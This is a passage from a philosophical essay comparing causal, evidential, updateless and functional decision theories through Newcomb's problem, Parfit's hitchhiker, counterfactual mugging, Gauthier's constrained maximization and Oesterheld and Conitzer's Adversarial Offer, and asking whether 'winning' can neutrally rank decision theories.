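Paying Omega: 4,950(1 − p)

Refusing Omega: 10,000p

Refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. Schwarz makes the same point with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, so one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If an agent is equally likely to face either problem and the predictors never err, one-boxers average $500,500 and two-boxers average $501,000.

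Some of Nesov's defenders answered that No-mega doesn't matter, since Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. A sceptic objected that this is updating, and asked why an agent who is allowed to consider Omega's appearance isn't also allowed to consider that the coin landed tails, in which case paying only loses her money.

A better reply accepts that the answer depends on the earlier probabilities. For every No-mega who rewards refusers, there could be another predictor who rewards payers. If the agent has no reason to think either more likely, their rewards cancel out and only Omega's offer affects the choice. A commenter on Schwarz's post similarly argued that real life often rewards people who are predictably trustworthy, while demons who punish them are rare. Schwarz answered that this argument may depend on treating utility as money. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation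 and each other, which gives them ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

In these replies, facts about the world determine which probabilities the agent should use, so she doesn't have to go back as far as possible. She has good reason not to be governed by the beliefs she held at the age of six. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related limit, which is that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. No real person could have drawn up a policy for all of them.

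This difficulty affects the hitchhiker much less than the mugged agent. She was in the desert, knew the driver's terms, and could work out there what each policy was worth. She actually held those beliefs an hour ago, so nobody has to invent them before asking whether she should pay.

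## Can the best procedure produce a bad decision?

Parfit holds that the hitchhiker can want to be someone who pays and still regard paying as a mistake. Schwarz takes a similar view of Newcomb's problem. He calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But in *On Functional Decision Theory* he regards one-boxing as irrational, while accepting that people who do it end up rich.

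PhilosophyStudent's 2013 post *Why one-box?* gives the two-boxer a similar position. She can agree that the rational decision theory to follow is one that one-boxes whenever the forecast has not yet been made, while holding that two-boxing is the rational decision.

Another forum user found this odd, because it seems to make someone a proponent of a theory it would be irrational to choose. PhilosophyStudent answered that "being a proponent of CDT" can mean either believing that CDT correctly describes which decisions are rational or intending to decide by CDT in every situation. Only the belief is consistent with wanting to be a one-boxer, since CDT itself recommends that anyone who can become a one-boxer in time do so.

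### Parfit and Gauthier on rational irrationality

Parfit made his case for rational irrationality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an example adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a father to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber will probably kill the whole family once he has the gold inside, to get rid of the witnesses. The father has a drug that briefly makes people wildly irrational. He takes it and tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. When the robber tortures him, he begs the robber to go on. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has little reason to carry them out.

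Taking the drug was the best thing the father could do, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit concluded that a good reason to acquire a disposition need not be a good reason for the acts that come from it.

The example shows that rational people can have reason to cause irrational behavior. It is less useful for understanding Newcomb's problem, because the drug stops the father from reasoning at all, while a one-boxer can think clearly and give reasons for her choice.

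The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Greene quotes his slogan, "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the person who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. He thought acts that express a rational disposition are rational for that reason.

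His main example concerns cooperation. A "straightforward maximizer" always does what is best for herself given what others do. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation ⅔, mutual defection ⅓ and being cheated 0. People can partly see each other's dispositions. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to cheat a constrained one. The average results are:

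Constrained: ⅓ + ⅓rp − ⅓(1 − r)q

Straightforward: ⅓ + ⅔rq

The constrained disposition is better when p/q is above (1 + r)/r, where p is how often constrained maximizers succeed in cooperating with each other, q is how often straightforward maximizers succeed in cheating them, and r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, a constrained maximizer in that population averages about 0.47 and a straightforward one about 0.37.

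A constrained maximizer who recognizes another one could still cheat and get 1 instead of ⅔, so cooperating is a mistake by the locally causal criterion. Gauthier denied that it is a mistake, because she wouldn't have had the opportunity to cheat if she had been disposed to take it.

Parfit tested Gauthier's principle with threats. It can be rational for a person to become someone who ignores threats, since few people will then bother to threaten her. But suppose someone threatens her by mistake, with a bomb that will kill them both, and she knows he will use it. The principle implies that it is rational for her to ignore the threat and die. Parfit thought this plainly false.

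Gauthier himself narrowed the principle in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). Under the revised version, carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done by never adopting it. The hitchhiker's payment meets this condition, because without the plan she would have been left in the desert. Ignoring the bomb threat does not, and neither would taking Left in MacAskill's Bomb case or paying Omega after tails.

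The narrower principle avoids the most alarming results, but it leaves an agent who follows it open to blackmail. A reliable blackmailer can foresee that she will give in once threatened, so he threatens her. She would do better on average if she were disposed to refuse. Gauthier could therefore no longer say that acts get their rationality from whichever disposition has the best expected results.

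In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) reaches a similar idea of inheritance without any predictors. He argues that agents often have to choose actions in groups, so the proper objects of rational choice are plans. An action is then rational because a rationally chosen plan prescribes it. He thinks the plan doesn't have to be the best one, because optimality isn't well defined for plans outside toy examples.

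Pollock also rejects the idea that one can rate plans and single actions separately and keep both results. Adopting a plan involves deciding to perform the actions in it. If a theory of plans recommends a plan containing an action that classical decision theory rejects, the two theories conflict, and at least one must be wrong. Pollock's view still doesn't support one-boxing. In his calculations, an act's effects spread only forward in time, so a plan adopted after the forecast would get no credit for the million. He also favors smoking in a version of the smoking lesion problem.

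### Rating acts, dispositions and everything else

In work begun in 2013 and published in 2021, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran gives a general scheme for disagreements like the one between Parfit and Gauthier. He classifies Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that correlates acts with states of the world. Newcomb's problem and the twins' dilemma, for example, can have the same payoffs but different causal structures. He classifies decision theories by the point or points in that structure where they place a hypothetical intervention, whose effects they count as relevant to rationality.

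The table applies this idea to four problems from earlier sections. In the right-hand column, the intervention on the agent's disposition comes before any forecast, but in the twins' dilemma it comes after the twins have been separated.

| Problem | Best act, intervening on the act | Best act, intervening on the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Pay |
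| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke |
| Separated twins | Defect | Defect |

Cooperation does better in the twins' dilemma only if we intervene further back, on whatever made both twins reason the same way. We therefore have more options than intervening on acts or dispositions, since we could make a change at many points in a causal history.

Easwaran also considers pluralist theories, which count more than one point. A pluralist can say that one-boxing is the rational disposition and two-boxing the rational act, without treating either as a correction of the other. Easwaran thinks some theories imply an unavoidable conflict between kinds of rationality that all matter. He calls this a "deep tragedy" at the heart of rationality, according to the description of *Newcomb's Paradox and the tragedy of rationality*, a 2015 episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking in which he appeared.

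This kind of pluralism has a close parallel in ethics. Act consequentialists judge an act by its own results. Rule consequentialists judge it by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results, much as the policy-level criterion judges a decision by the best policy. Global consequentialists, including Philip Pettit, Michael Smith and Shelly Kagan, judge acts, rules and motives each by their own results, so the rating of one doesn't determine the ratings of the others.

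Parfit's example of a loving mother, Clare, shows how the ratings can differ. Clare can give her child some benefit or a stranger a much larger one. Because she loves her child, she helps him. An act consequentialist must say that she acts wrongly, since helping the stranger would do more good. But if she loved her child less, everyone might be worse off overall, so she has good reason to keep the motive that made her act wrongly. Parfit called such acts blameless wrongdoing.

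The one-boxer who has adopted the best procedure is in a similar position, if the causal theorist is right about her act. Her decision costs her $1,000, but she shouldn't want to be without the procedure that led to it.

### When both ratings can't be satisfied

One can consistently rate a procedure highly and a decision it produces poorly. A company with the best available hiring method can still hire someone unsuitable. But that mistake comes from missing information, whereas the one-boxer can foresee her supposed mistake, and her procedure requires it.

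An agent with the best possible ratings would have the one-boxing procedure when the predictor examines her and would take both boxes afterwards. She would get $1,001,000, but she can't plan on this, because an accurate predictor would foresee the switch and leave the opaque box empty.

In 2003 the philosopher Bart Streumer raised a related objection to global consequentialism. He argued that consequentialism can apply only to things that belong to a combination the agent can bring about. If Clare can't keep her love for her child and also help the stranger, it is unhelpful to say she ought to do both. A pluralist about decision theory can avoid the problem by treating the ratings as assessments rather than instructions. But an agent in front of the boxes still needs to know what to do, and she can't work that out from the two assessments.

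One of PhilosophyStudent's critics asked whether, once the scan is finished and the boxes are either full or empty, the agent should follow her algorithm and collect the million or choose the better act and collect the thousand. The causal theorist answers that only the act is now under her control, so she should take both boxes. This answer is clear, but it means the rating of acts settles what to do whenever there is a choice to make. An agent who always chooses by that rating will take both boxes, and the predictor will expect her to.

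Qiaochu_Yuan tried to make the loss more vivid by replacing the million with the life of the agent's daughter. PhilosophyStudent replied that a two-boxer's daughter dies because of the agent's earlier type, which the agent can no longer control. Higher stakes don't change the argument's structure, since a two-boxer who could still save her daughter would do so, but they do show that the dispute isn't only about words. PhilosophyStudent had suspected that philosophers and forum users meant different things by "rational" and were answering different questions. But another user pointed out that someone who thinks a person facing the boxes should actually take both disagrees with someone who thinks she should take one.

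*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes the common assumption on the forum that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. It quotes Yudkowsky's principle that a rational agent never envies someone else's "mere choices". He argues that Rachel, a two-boxer, envies the one-boxer Irene only for her choice, regardless of how Irene made it.

Rachel can reply, as Lewis did for two-boxers in general, that the million was never there for her to take. She envies Irene's full box. Yudkowsky's principle would count against her only if Irene's choice includes the forecast that went with it, and causal decision theorists deny that it does.

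### A standard for judging and a procedure for using

Rating decisions and procedures separately is more useful when one person designs an agent and another judges its choices. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which a person follows when deciding. A utilitarian may believe the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise people to keep promises without calculating, because their calculations would often be biased.

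In an online discussion about decision theory and AI, a commentator sympathetic to CDT applied this distinction to CDT. Under the CDT criterion, a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. The CDT procedure is a program that outputs only such decisions. The commentator saw the criterion's appeal but didn't think anyone should build AI systems that always follow the procedure. They knew of a few other people with the same view, none of whom wanted to build such systems, but acknowledged that this was a small sample.

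This position is consistent because building a machine is an act with effects. If predictors will examine the machine after its designers finish it, installing a one-boxing program causes the predictors to fill more boxes. By the causal criterion, the designers should therefore install that program, even though some of the machine's later decisions will be irrational by the same criterion.

The commentator compared this with a rival criterion, by which an act is rational only if it would come from the procedure with the most expected value over the agent's lifetime. The rival criterion also favors building a one-boxer, so the commentator doubted that designers need to settle which criterion is true.

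A criterion that nobody should install still makes a practical difference for an agent who learns of the problem too late, despite one opponent's objection that it makes none. Suppose a predictor made a forecast yesterday and the agent has made no prior commitment. The causal criterion then requires her to take both boxes, while the rival criterion requires her to take one. The two criteria disagree only about agents who are still free to choose after the relevant forecast, but Newcomb's problem was about those agents from the start.

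The discussion then turned to which defect was worse. The causal criterion is "self-effacing", meaning it sometimes recommends against using it as a procedure. The rival criterion, which favors taking Left in the Bomb case, violates a principle the commentator called "Don't Make Things Worse", which is closely related to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs.

The opponent replied that habitually obeying "Don't Make Things Worse" itself makes things worse. The commentator answered that this only repeats that the causal criterion is self-effacing. This answer seems right. The results of habitually obeying a principle are evidence about which habits to have. They count against the principle as a standard for single decisions only if one already thinks that a standard must recommend its own use.

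### Would a causal agent rewrite itself?

Robert_Unwin saw self-effacement as a sign of something wrong with the interest in causal credit. He imagined a CDT agent that briefly considers that it might face Newcomb problems and can easily modify its own program. CDT seems to recommend that it replace itself with an agent that one-boxes. After the change, the agent no longer cares whether its decisions cause its gains. He concluded that the interest in causal credit is "extremely brittle", since an agent that can modify itself loses that interest as soon as it hears about the problem.

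He was drawing on Yudkowsky (2010), who claimed in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a causal decision-maker would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* makes the stronger claim that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use causal decision theory would soon modify itself to stop using it.

A small chance of meeting a predictor is enough to justify an agent rewriting itself to one-box. Committing to one-boxing before a 99% accurate forecast is worth $979,000, so an agent that gives such a meeting a probability of one in 10,000 should pay up to $97.90 for the rewrite.

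But the agent would not turn itself into a general one-boxer. If a predictor examined it before the rewrite, the rewrite can't put anything in the box, and one-boxing would lose $1,000. Let f be the share of Newcomb problems in which the forecast came first. The average gains per problem, compared with always two-boxing, are:

One-box in every case: 979,000(1 − f) − 1,000f

One-box only if the forecast came after the rewrite: 979,000(1 − f)

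The selective program is better whenever f is above zero. Forum users have worked out some of its stranger behavior. It would cooperate with a copy of itself made after the rewrite but defect against a twin that split off before it, because its decision to rewrite itself had no effect on that twin. It would also treat two equally accurate predictors differently if one had copied its program a moment before the rewrite and the other a moment after.

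CDT therefore leads an agent to adopt a program that still assigns credit causally, but to the decision to rewrite itself. This program isn't timeless or functional decision theory. The agent one-boxes later because its earlier decision to become a one-boxer caused someone to fill the box. If it can't influence a forecast, it still takes both boxes.

One user suggested saying that an agent creates a successor and shuts itself down, instead of saying that it "self-modifies". On that description, the original agent correctly follows the causal criterion in its last decision. Part of that decision is to create a successor that is indifferent to the criterion.

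More generally, having reason to give up a standard doesn't show that the standard is mistaken. The father in Parfit's example takes a drug that stops him from trying to protect his children, because taking it is the best way to protect them. His aim is brittle in Robert_Unwin's sense, but it isn't misguided. Similarly, if a billionaire paid people to become bad at arithmetic, a good arithmetician might correctly add up what the money was worth and accept it.

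Robert_Unwin considered one way a two-boxer might resist the rewrite. She might treat never giving up a local causal gain as fundamental, and so refuse any change that would lead her to give one up. He thought this would turn a theory of how to pursue one's goals into a claim about what those goals should be. He was right about such an agent, but an ordinary causal theorist wants money, sees that the rewrite will bring her more, and accepts it.

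The argument gives a designer good reason not to rely on unmodified CDT where predictors are likely, but it has less force against someone who uses causal credit only to judge a decision after the boxes are filled.

### Demski's case against a reconciliation

In a recent essay, Demski argues that one can't settle the dispute by saying that updateless theories rate policies while CDT and EDT rate acts. He begins with what a decision problem is.

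Many philosophers think of decision theory as advice. They start from an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at one moment, which Demski collectively calls a "decision-point". He thinks this leaves out whether the agent could be in that situation at all. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, a CDT agent is supposed to believe that smoking is evidence of a lesion. That belief is wrong whether everyone follows CDT or only she does. If everyone does, everyone smokes, so smoking is no longer evidence of a lesion. If only she does, the statistics about other people don't apply to her.

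Demski therefore takes a designer's point of view. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem takes a procedure and returns a result, possibly after running the procedure on several decision-points. The problem has no access to the procedure's code. We can then put different procedures into the same problem and compare their average results.

He adds that the comparison is fair only if the agent's beliefs are "calibrated", meaning that they match what happens when that procedure is put into the problem. He offers two versions of this requirement:

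- **Observation-calibration.** The agent's beliefs must be accurate given what she observes, but the problem may also ask what she would do on seeing something that never happens.
- **Subjective-state calibration.** If a predictor asks about an imaginary situation, the agent must know that she might be imaginary and have accurate odds about it.

Demski prefers observation-calibration because it seems more general. It allows a predictor to ask how an agent would respond to an empty box and then fill the box because of her answer. If we judge procedures by their average results on such problems, the best one takes one box when both boxes are transparent and pays in counterfactual mugging. He concludes that the updateless agent isn't simply answering a different question, because both sides face the same problem and she does better at it.

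His other argument is about what makes something a single agent. An agent's decisions should share a purpose, just as an animal's parts and activities work together, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. One test he suggests is to look for a Pareto improvement, a change of procedure that is better from the point of view of at least one decision-point and worse from none. If there is such a change, the agent is in conflict with herself.

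Demski acknowledges that an updateless agent needs earlier beliefs, which his definition of a problem doesn't supply. So each observation-calibrated problem has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs. He also says he might be persuaded that the two kinds of calibration can express the same problems.

A causal theorist's best answer is that comparing average results already rates procedures. If a decision problem is defined as something we put a procedure into, the best solution will be the best procedure. The theorist can accept that result and still ask what an agent should do at one decision point, given what the agent knows there. Demski cites Lewis as wanting decision theory to advise even agents who are somewhat mistaken about themselves. A designer has no reason to build in such mistakes, but people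 who already have them still need advice.

The argument about conflict also depends on how the procedures rank at each decision-point. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, an agent who always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. Always paying is better than always refusing after either result, so Demski's test counts against the agent who refuses. In the original version, the only decision comes after tails, where paying loses $100. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying is better when judged from the desert but $1,000 worse when judged from the town. Refusing does not fail the test in either of these two cases if the procedures are ranked using the beliefs the agent has at each decision-point.

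To find a conflict in those cases, Demski would have to assume that the mugged agent still cares about the average over both results of the coin toss, and that the hitchhiker in town still weighs the chance of being left in the desert. But an agent might care only about the world she is actually in, and she could then refuse to pay without any internal conflict. Demski allows for this in a part of the essay he describes as unfinished, where the agent's uncertainty about what she values can include how Omega's coin really landed.

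## Is winning a neutral test of decision theories?

Demski compares procedures by running them on the same decision problem and averaging their winnings. Most arguments for one-boxing rely on a comparison like this, which looks fair because both sides want the money. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argues that it can't settle the dispute because there is no agreed way to score a decision theory, even on a single problem.

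A single agent's winnings depend partly on luck, so decision theories have to be scored by some kind of expected value. But CDT, EDT and FDT define expected value differently, and each theory's followers score highest under that theory's definition. Oesterheld adapts a term from computer science and calls the search for a metric "decision theory-complete", meaning that choosing a metric is probably as hard as choosing a theory.

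A problem called XOR Blackmail shows how much the metric matters. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and may send her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

By EDT, an agent who gets the letter should pay, because paying is evidence that her house is sound. By CDT she should refuse, because paying doesn't remove termites. One forum user claimed that an experiment could prove EDT wrong: let 1,000 people play, half of them with termites, and see who does best. Another replied that anyone who gets the letter and pays comes out $999,000 ahead. If the predictor never errs, the average losses support both of them:

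| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| Only those who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The experimenter has to choose a row before declaring a winner. A causal theorist wouldn't use either row, because she holds the termites fixed and so calculates that paying costs $1,000 whether or not the house has them.

Oesterheld (2019) describes a similar difficulty for a machine that tries to earn a high score from an overseer. If the overseer scores each act by its expected value, she needs a decision theory to calculate that value. The machine's choices then depend on both its own decision theory and hers.

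*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best. It lists eight things that "better" could mean. If a miracle overrode an agent's program at the moment of choice, the predictor would not have foreseen it, and two-boxing would pay more. Among actual agents, those who choose as EDT recommends do better, more or less by definition. Other meanings concern agents who adopt a theory, or programmers who build agents to follow one. The essay argues that once we specify which meaning we intend, there is nothing left to debate.

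A commenter compared decision theory to chemistry before the discovery of the elements, when people had several useful ways of thinking about materials and might have thought there was no better one. Another replied that this comparison suits people who want to build useful agents and can say what they want those agents to do. Much of the debate, though, seems to be about what is rational, regardless of what anyone wants to build.

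### Do FDT and CDT disagree about what an agent is?

Sylvester Kollin has a different objection to scoring FDT against CDT. Following Garrabrant, Kollin sorts decision theories by whether they count causes or evidence, whether they use present or earlier beliefs, and whether they treat the agent as a particular physical thing or as an algorithm that several physical things can run. On this scheme, FDT is an updateless version of CDT for agents that are algorithms.

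In the twins' dilemma, only the third choice matters. If the agent is an algorithm, her twin runs it too, so the twin is also her and will do whatever she does. If she is one physical person, the twin is someone else. Kollin argues that these are two different decision problems, because a decision problem includes an agent. The FDT agent's million therefore can't show that her theory is better than CDT. Kollin compares the case to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and suffering matter but disagree about which beings are conscious. They will often give different advice, but that difference isn't evidence for or against their shared ethical theory.

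Kollin invents "genetic decision theory", under which an agent is her genes. Identical twins then count as one agent, so they cooperate and get a million each. Genetic decision theory "outperforms" CDT, but nobody would think this is a reason to believe that people are their genes.

Commenters replied that the parody fails because genetic decision theory leads to false predictions. Suppose one identical twin follows it and the other follows CDT. The first cooperates, expecting her twin to do the same, and gets nothing, when she would have got $1,000 by defecting. Someone who grew up with a twin who often chose differently should know not to treat the two of them as one agent.

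Kollin agreed that the genetic view is bad, but took this to support the original argument. The view is bad because it is inaccurate, so we should compare ideas of what an agent is by their accuracy, not by winnings.

Accuracy can rule out the genetic view, but it doesn't obviously favor FDT over CDT. A CDT agent can correctly predict that an exact copy of her will defect when she does, and she may know that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is running a copy of her. But she doesn't count what the copy does as an effect of her decision. She and the FDT agent can make all the same forecasts and still disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing their options.

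Another commenter suggested a tournament like those of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had programs play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment* does something similar by simulating competition between FDT and other theories. But the winner can depend on how often each problem comes up. A counterfactual mugging gains an FDT agent $4,950 on average, while meeting Schwarz's Alice leaves an FDT agent $9 worse off than a CDT agent. In a tournament with only these two problems, FDT agents would fall behind CDT agents if they met Alice more than 550 times as often as they faced a counterfactual mugging.

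### Ruling out rigged problems

No decision theory can win on every problem because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, any theory does worse than some rival on a problem that rewards people just for using the rival. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on "fair" problems. In a fair problem the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem.

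Suppose a billionaire gives $1,000,000 to anyone who doesn't use FDT. An agent who looked up all of FDT's answers in a table would behave exactly like an FDT agent in every situation, yet she would get the million and the FDT agent wouldn't. The problem is unfair because it pays people for how they decide rather than what they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since the predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to one-box, however they reach that decision.

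In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that "depends" can mean several things. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz can find a meaning that makes FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. He sees no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always wins.

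Even when a problem counts as fair on FDT's reading, it can be unclear which agents win. One forum user imagines a miserly predictor who lets every two-boxer play but only 0.01% of one-boxers. One-boxers who get to play win $1,000,000 each, but the average across all one-boxers is $100, compared with $1,000 for two-boxers. The problem counts as fair because the predictor responds only to what people would do, but which group wins depends on whether we count the people who never got to play.

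One-boxers usually taunt two-boxers for being poorer, but Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* describes a case in which two-boxers end up richer. The agent cares only about how much she can spend today. Each morning she receives a pension of $1,000 if she took two boxes the day before and $100 if she took one. After she has received it, a psychologist who predicts her choice with 99% accuracy sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $10, and the opaque one holds $100 if he expects her to take it alone and nothing otherwise.

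EDT recommends one box, because her choice is no evidence about a pension she has already seen. CDT recommends two. Their followers' daily incomes are:

| | Most days | When the prediction is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $200 | $100 | $199 |
| Two-boxer | $1,010 | $1,110 | $1,011 |

The two-boxers could now ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich. Schwarz thinks this would be unfair, because the two-boxers took both boxes to get an extra $10 and didn't care that it would also raise the next day's pension. He thinks the usual taunt against two-boxers is unfair for much the same reason.

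Lewis argued that nobody could openly reward choices that are irrational by EDT's standards, and Schwarz's story is nearly a counterexample. The reward arrives a day late, when the person who earned it no longer cares, so it never gives her a reason to take two boxes. Schwarz also describes a version with a line of copies, each of whom cares only about her own money and sets the next copy's pension.

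One-boxers can answer that we should compare people with the same pension, among whom one-boxers average $88 a day more. But two-boxers can reply that the people compared should also have the same amount in the opaque box, and then two-boxers get $10 more. Gallow's Erica and Chloe disagree in the same way about which players to compare.

An FDT agent would take both boxes, because if the same procedure chose yesterday, fixing its output at "two boxes" also fixes yesterday's choice and so raises today's pension. The story therefore counts against EDT by both the policy-level and the causal criterion.

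### Can anyone make a causal agent lose money willingly?

A CDT agent does badly in Newcomb's problem, but he doesn't lose anything he had. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case where he hands over money he could have kept. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate, and he has no way to choose at random.

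| | She expected box 1 | She expected box 2 | She expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As in Spencer and Wells's game with the frustrating predictor, the boxes can't both be empty, so the buyer must think at least one of them has at least a ½ probability of being full. According to CDT, buying that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. But the box he buys is full only 25% of the time, so on average he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. EDT recommends buying neither.

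The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer still expects to gain at least 10 cents, while the seller makes 12 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online and has won 61% more rounds than it has lost, so people can be predictable even when they are trying not to be.

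This differs from a problem that rewards a named theory, because the seller's rules refer only to purchases and the buyer can always keep his money. Other people also have a reason to set it up. A causal theorist might ignore Newcomb's problem because she will never meet a predictor who gives away millions, but a seller could profit from finding CDT agents.

The expected loss of 25 cents is the average among people who buy a box. EDT would measure it that way, so it is still not a neutral score. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the meaning of "expectation" is part of the dispute, so they add a second scenario with a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes.

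On Monday, the CDT buyer predicts his own purchase as he would predict anyone else's. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

The simplest causal reply is that he should toss a coin on Tuesday. If the seller can't predict the toss, he gains 50 cents on average. But standard CDT never requires him to toss a coin, because he would consider it only when he thought the boxes equally good. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one.

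In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the calculation that leads the buyer to buy a box, because he thinks an agent should choose an act only if it looks best by the beliefs he has when he chooses it. As the buyer inclines toward box 1, he should come to think it empty, and box 2 then looks better. If he inclines toward box 2, box 1 looks better. If he inclines toward buying neither, both boxes look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. Schwarz suggests that if she can foresee it, perhaps no choice is rationally required or forbidden. Paying 20 cents on Monday might then be sensible for someone who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday.

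Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several changes to CDT. In one, the buyer assigns each box a range of probabilities and judges each purchase by the worst of them. He then buys neither box, since either might well be empty. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is the better choice under CDT whatever the probabilities are.

Another option is to follow the plan he would have committed to before his first decision. He then turns down the Monday offer, but the rule doesn't help if he faces only the Tuesday sale. The rule also makes irrelevant choices matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under this rule she should one-box, because her first decision came before the examination, but she should two-box if she never had the peppermint choice.

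A causal theorist could also defend the Monday payment. On Monday the buyer controls only whether he pays the 20 cents, not what he will do on Tuesday, so he can't choose to turn down both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that the buyer's view of a choice may change over time, as a CDT agent's view of committing to one-box does once the predictor has made her forecast. But nothing like that forecast comes between Monday and Tuesday. They call the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to standard CDT.

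Both sides can agree that the buyer is 20 cents poorer than he needed to be, even if they define expected value differently. In that respect the second scenario is more neutral than the taunt about riches. But to count the loss against CDT, we must also assume that a rational person's choices on different days should fit together, not just that each should be right when he makes it.

Schwarz also discusses a game from Gallow in which CDT agents lose money but can still say that the set-up favored others. The agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor puts nothing in the box he expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a $100 debt in the one before. If the predictor never errs, a CDT agent always swaps a $100 debt for an empty box and loses $60. An EDT agent keeps an empty box and loses nothing, although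 she could have gained $40 by swapping. Gallow thinks CDT agents can't blame their losses here on worse opportunities, but Schwarz points out that they always start with the debt.

### Four meanings of winning

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that no standard of performance can determine which principles of rationality we should adopt. They consider four possible meanings of "winning".

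Winning might mean never following a plan that is certain to leave you worse off than another. Some of the best-known arguments for expected utility use this standard. They show that a person who avoids certain losses must act as if she had some set of probabilities and some utility function, but they don't determine which ones. The Adversarial Offer has a similar limit. A CDT agent who judges each purchase by the worst probabilities avoids the 20-cent loss, and so does an EDT agent, but they still disagree about Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and denies that there is a single decision-maker across time. On his view, the buyer on Tuesday needn't protect the buyer on Monday from a loss.

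Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods try different strategies, keep the most successful and eventually do about as well as the best of them. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this takes many attempts, while some mistakes are permanent. Their example is an intervention on an advanced AI system that might lead to catastrophe. Repetition also wouldn't make the test neutral in Newcomb's problem. A learner would soon find that one-boxing had earned more money, but it would be relying on the same averages that EDT uses, so a causal theorist would say that it had confused a correlation with an effect.

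A third meaning of winning is having done well in the past. Past success is a guide only if whatever produced it is still at work. Gut feelings may be better for judging people than for picking stocks, and we need to understand something about why they work to know when to trust them. That understanding can't rest on past success alone, or we would need a further reason to trust that success. Clifton and DiGiovanni think we eventually have to rely on principles such as Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations. The razor's good record doesn't prove that it will keep working, because, as Yudkowsky observed in 2007, the evidence so far fits equally well with the razor failing from tomorrow.

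Finally, people may say that a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right to them. Someone who finds it obvious that you shouldn't pay a blackmailer may say that CDT wins in that case. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this judgment expresses an intuition about the act rather than a measure of its results.

They don't conclude that every theory is equally good. We can still reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as we do in ethics. One commenter replied that Occam's razor is less about which hypothesis to believe than about which would be easiest to disprove next. If so, the razor can help us plan research, but it is less useful for choices we must make before the research is done.

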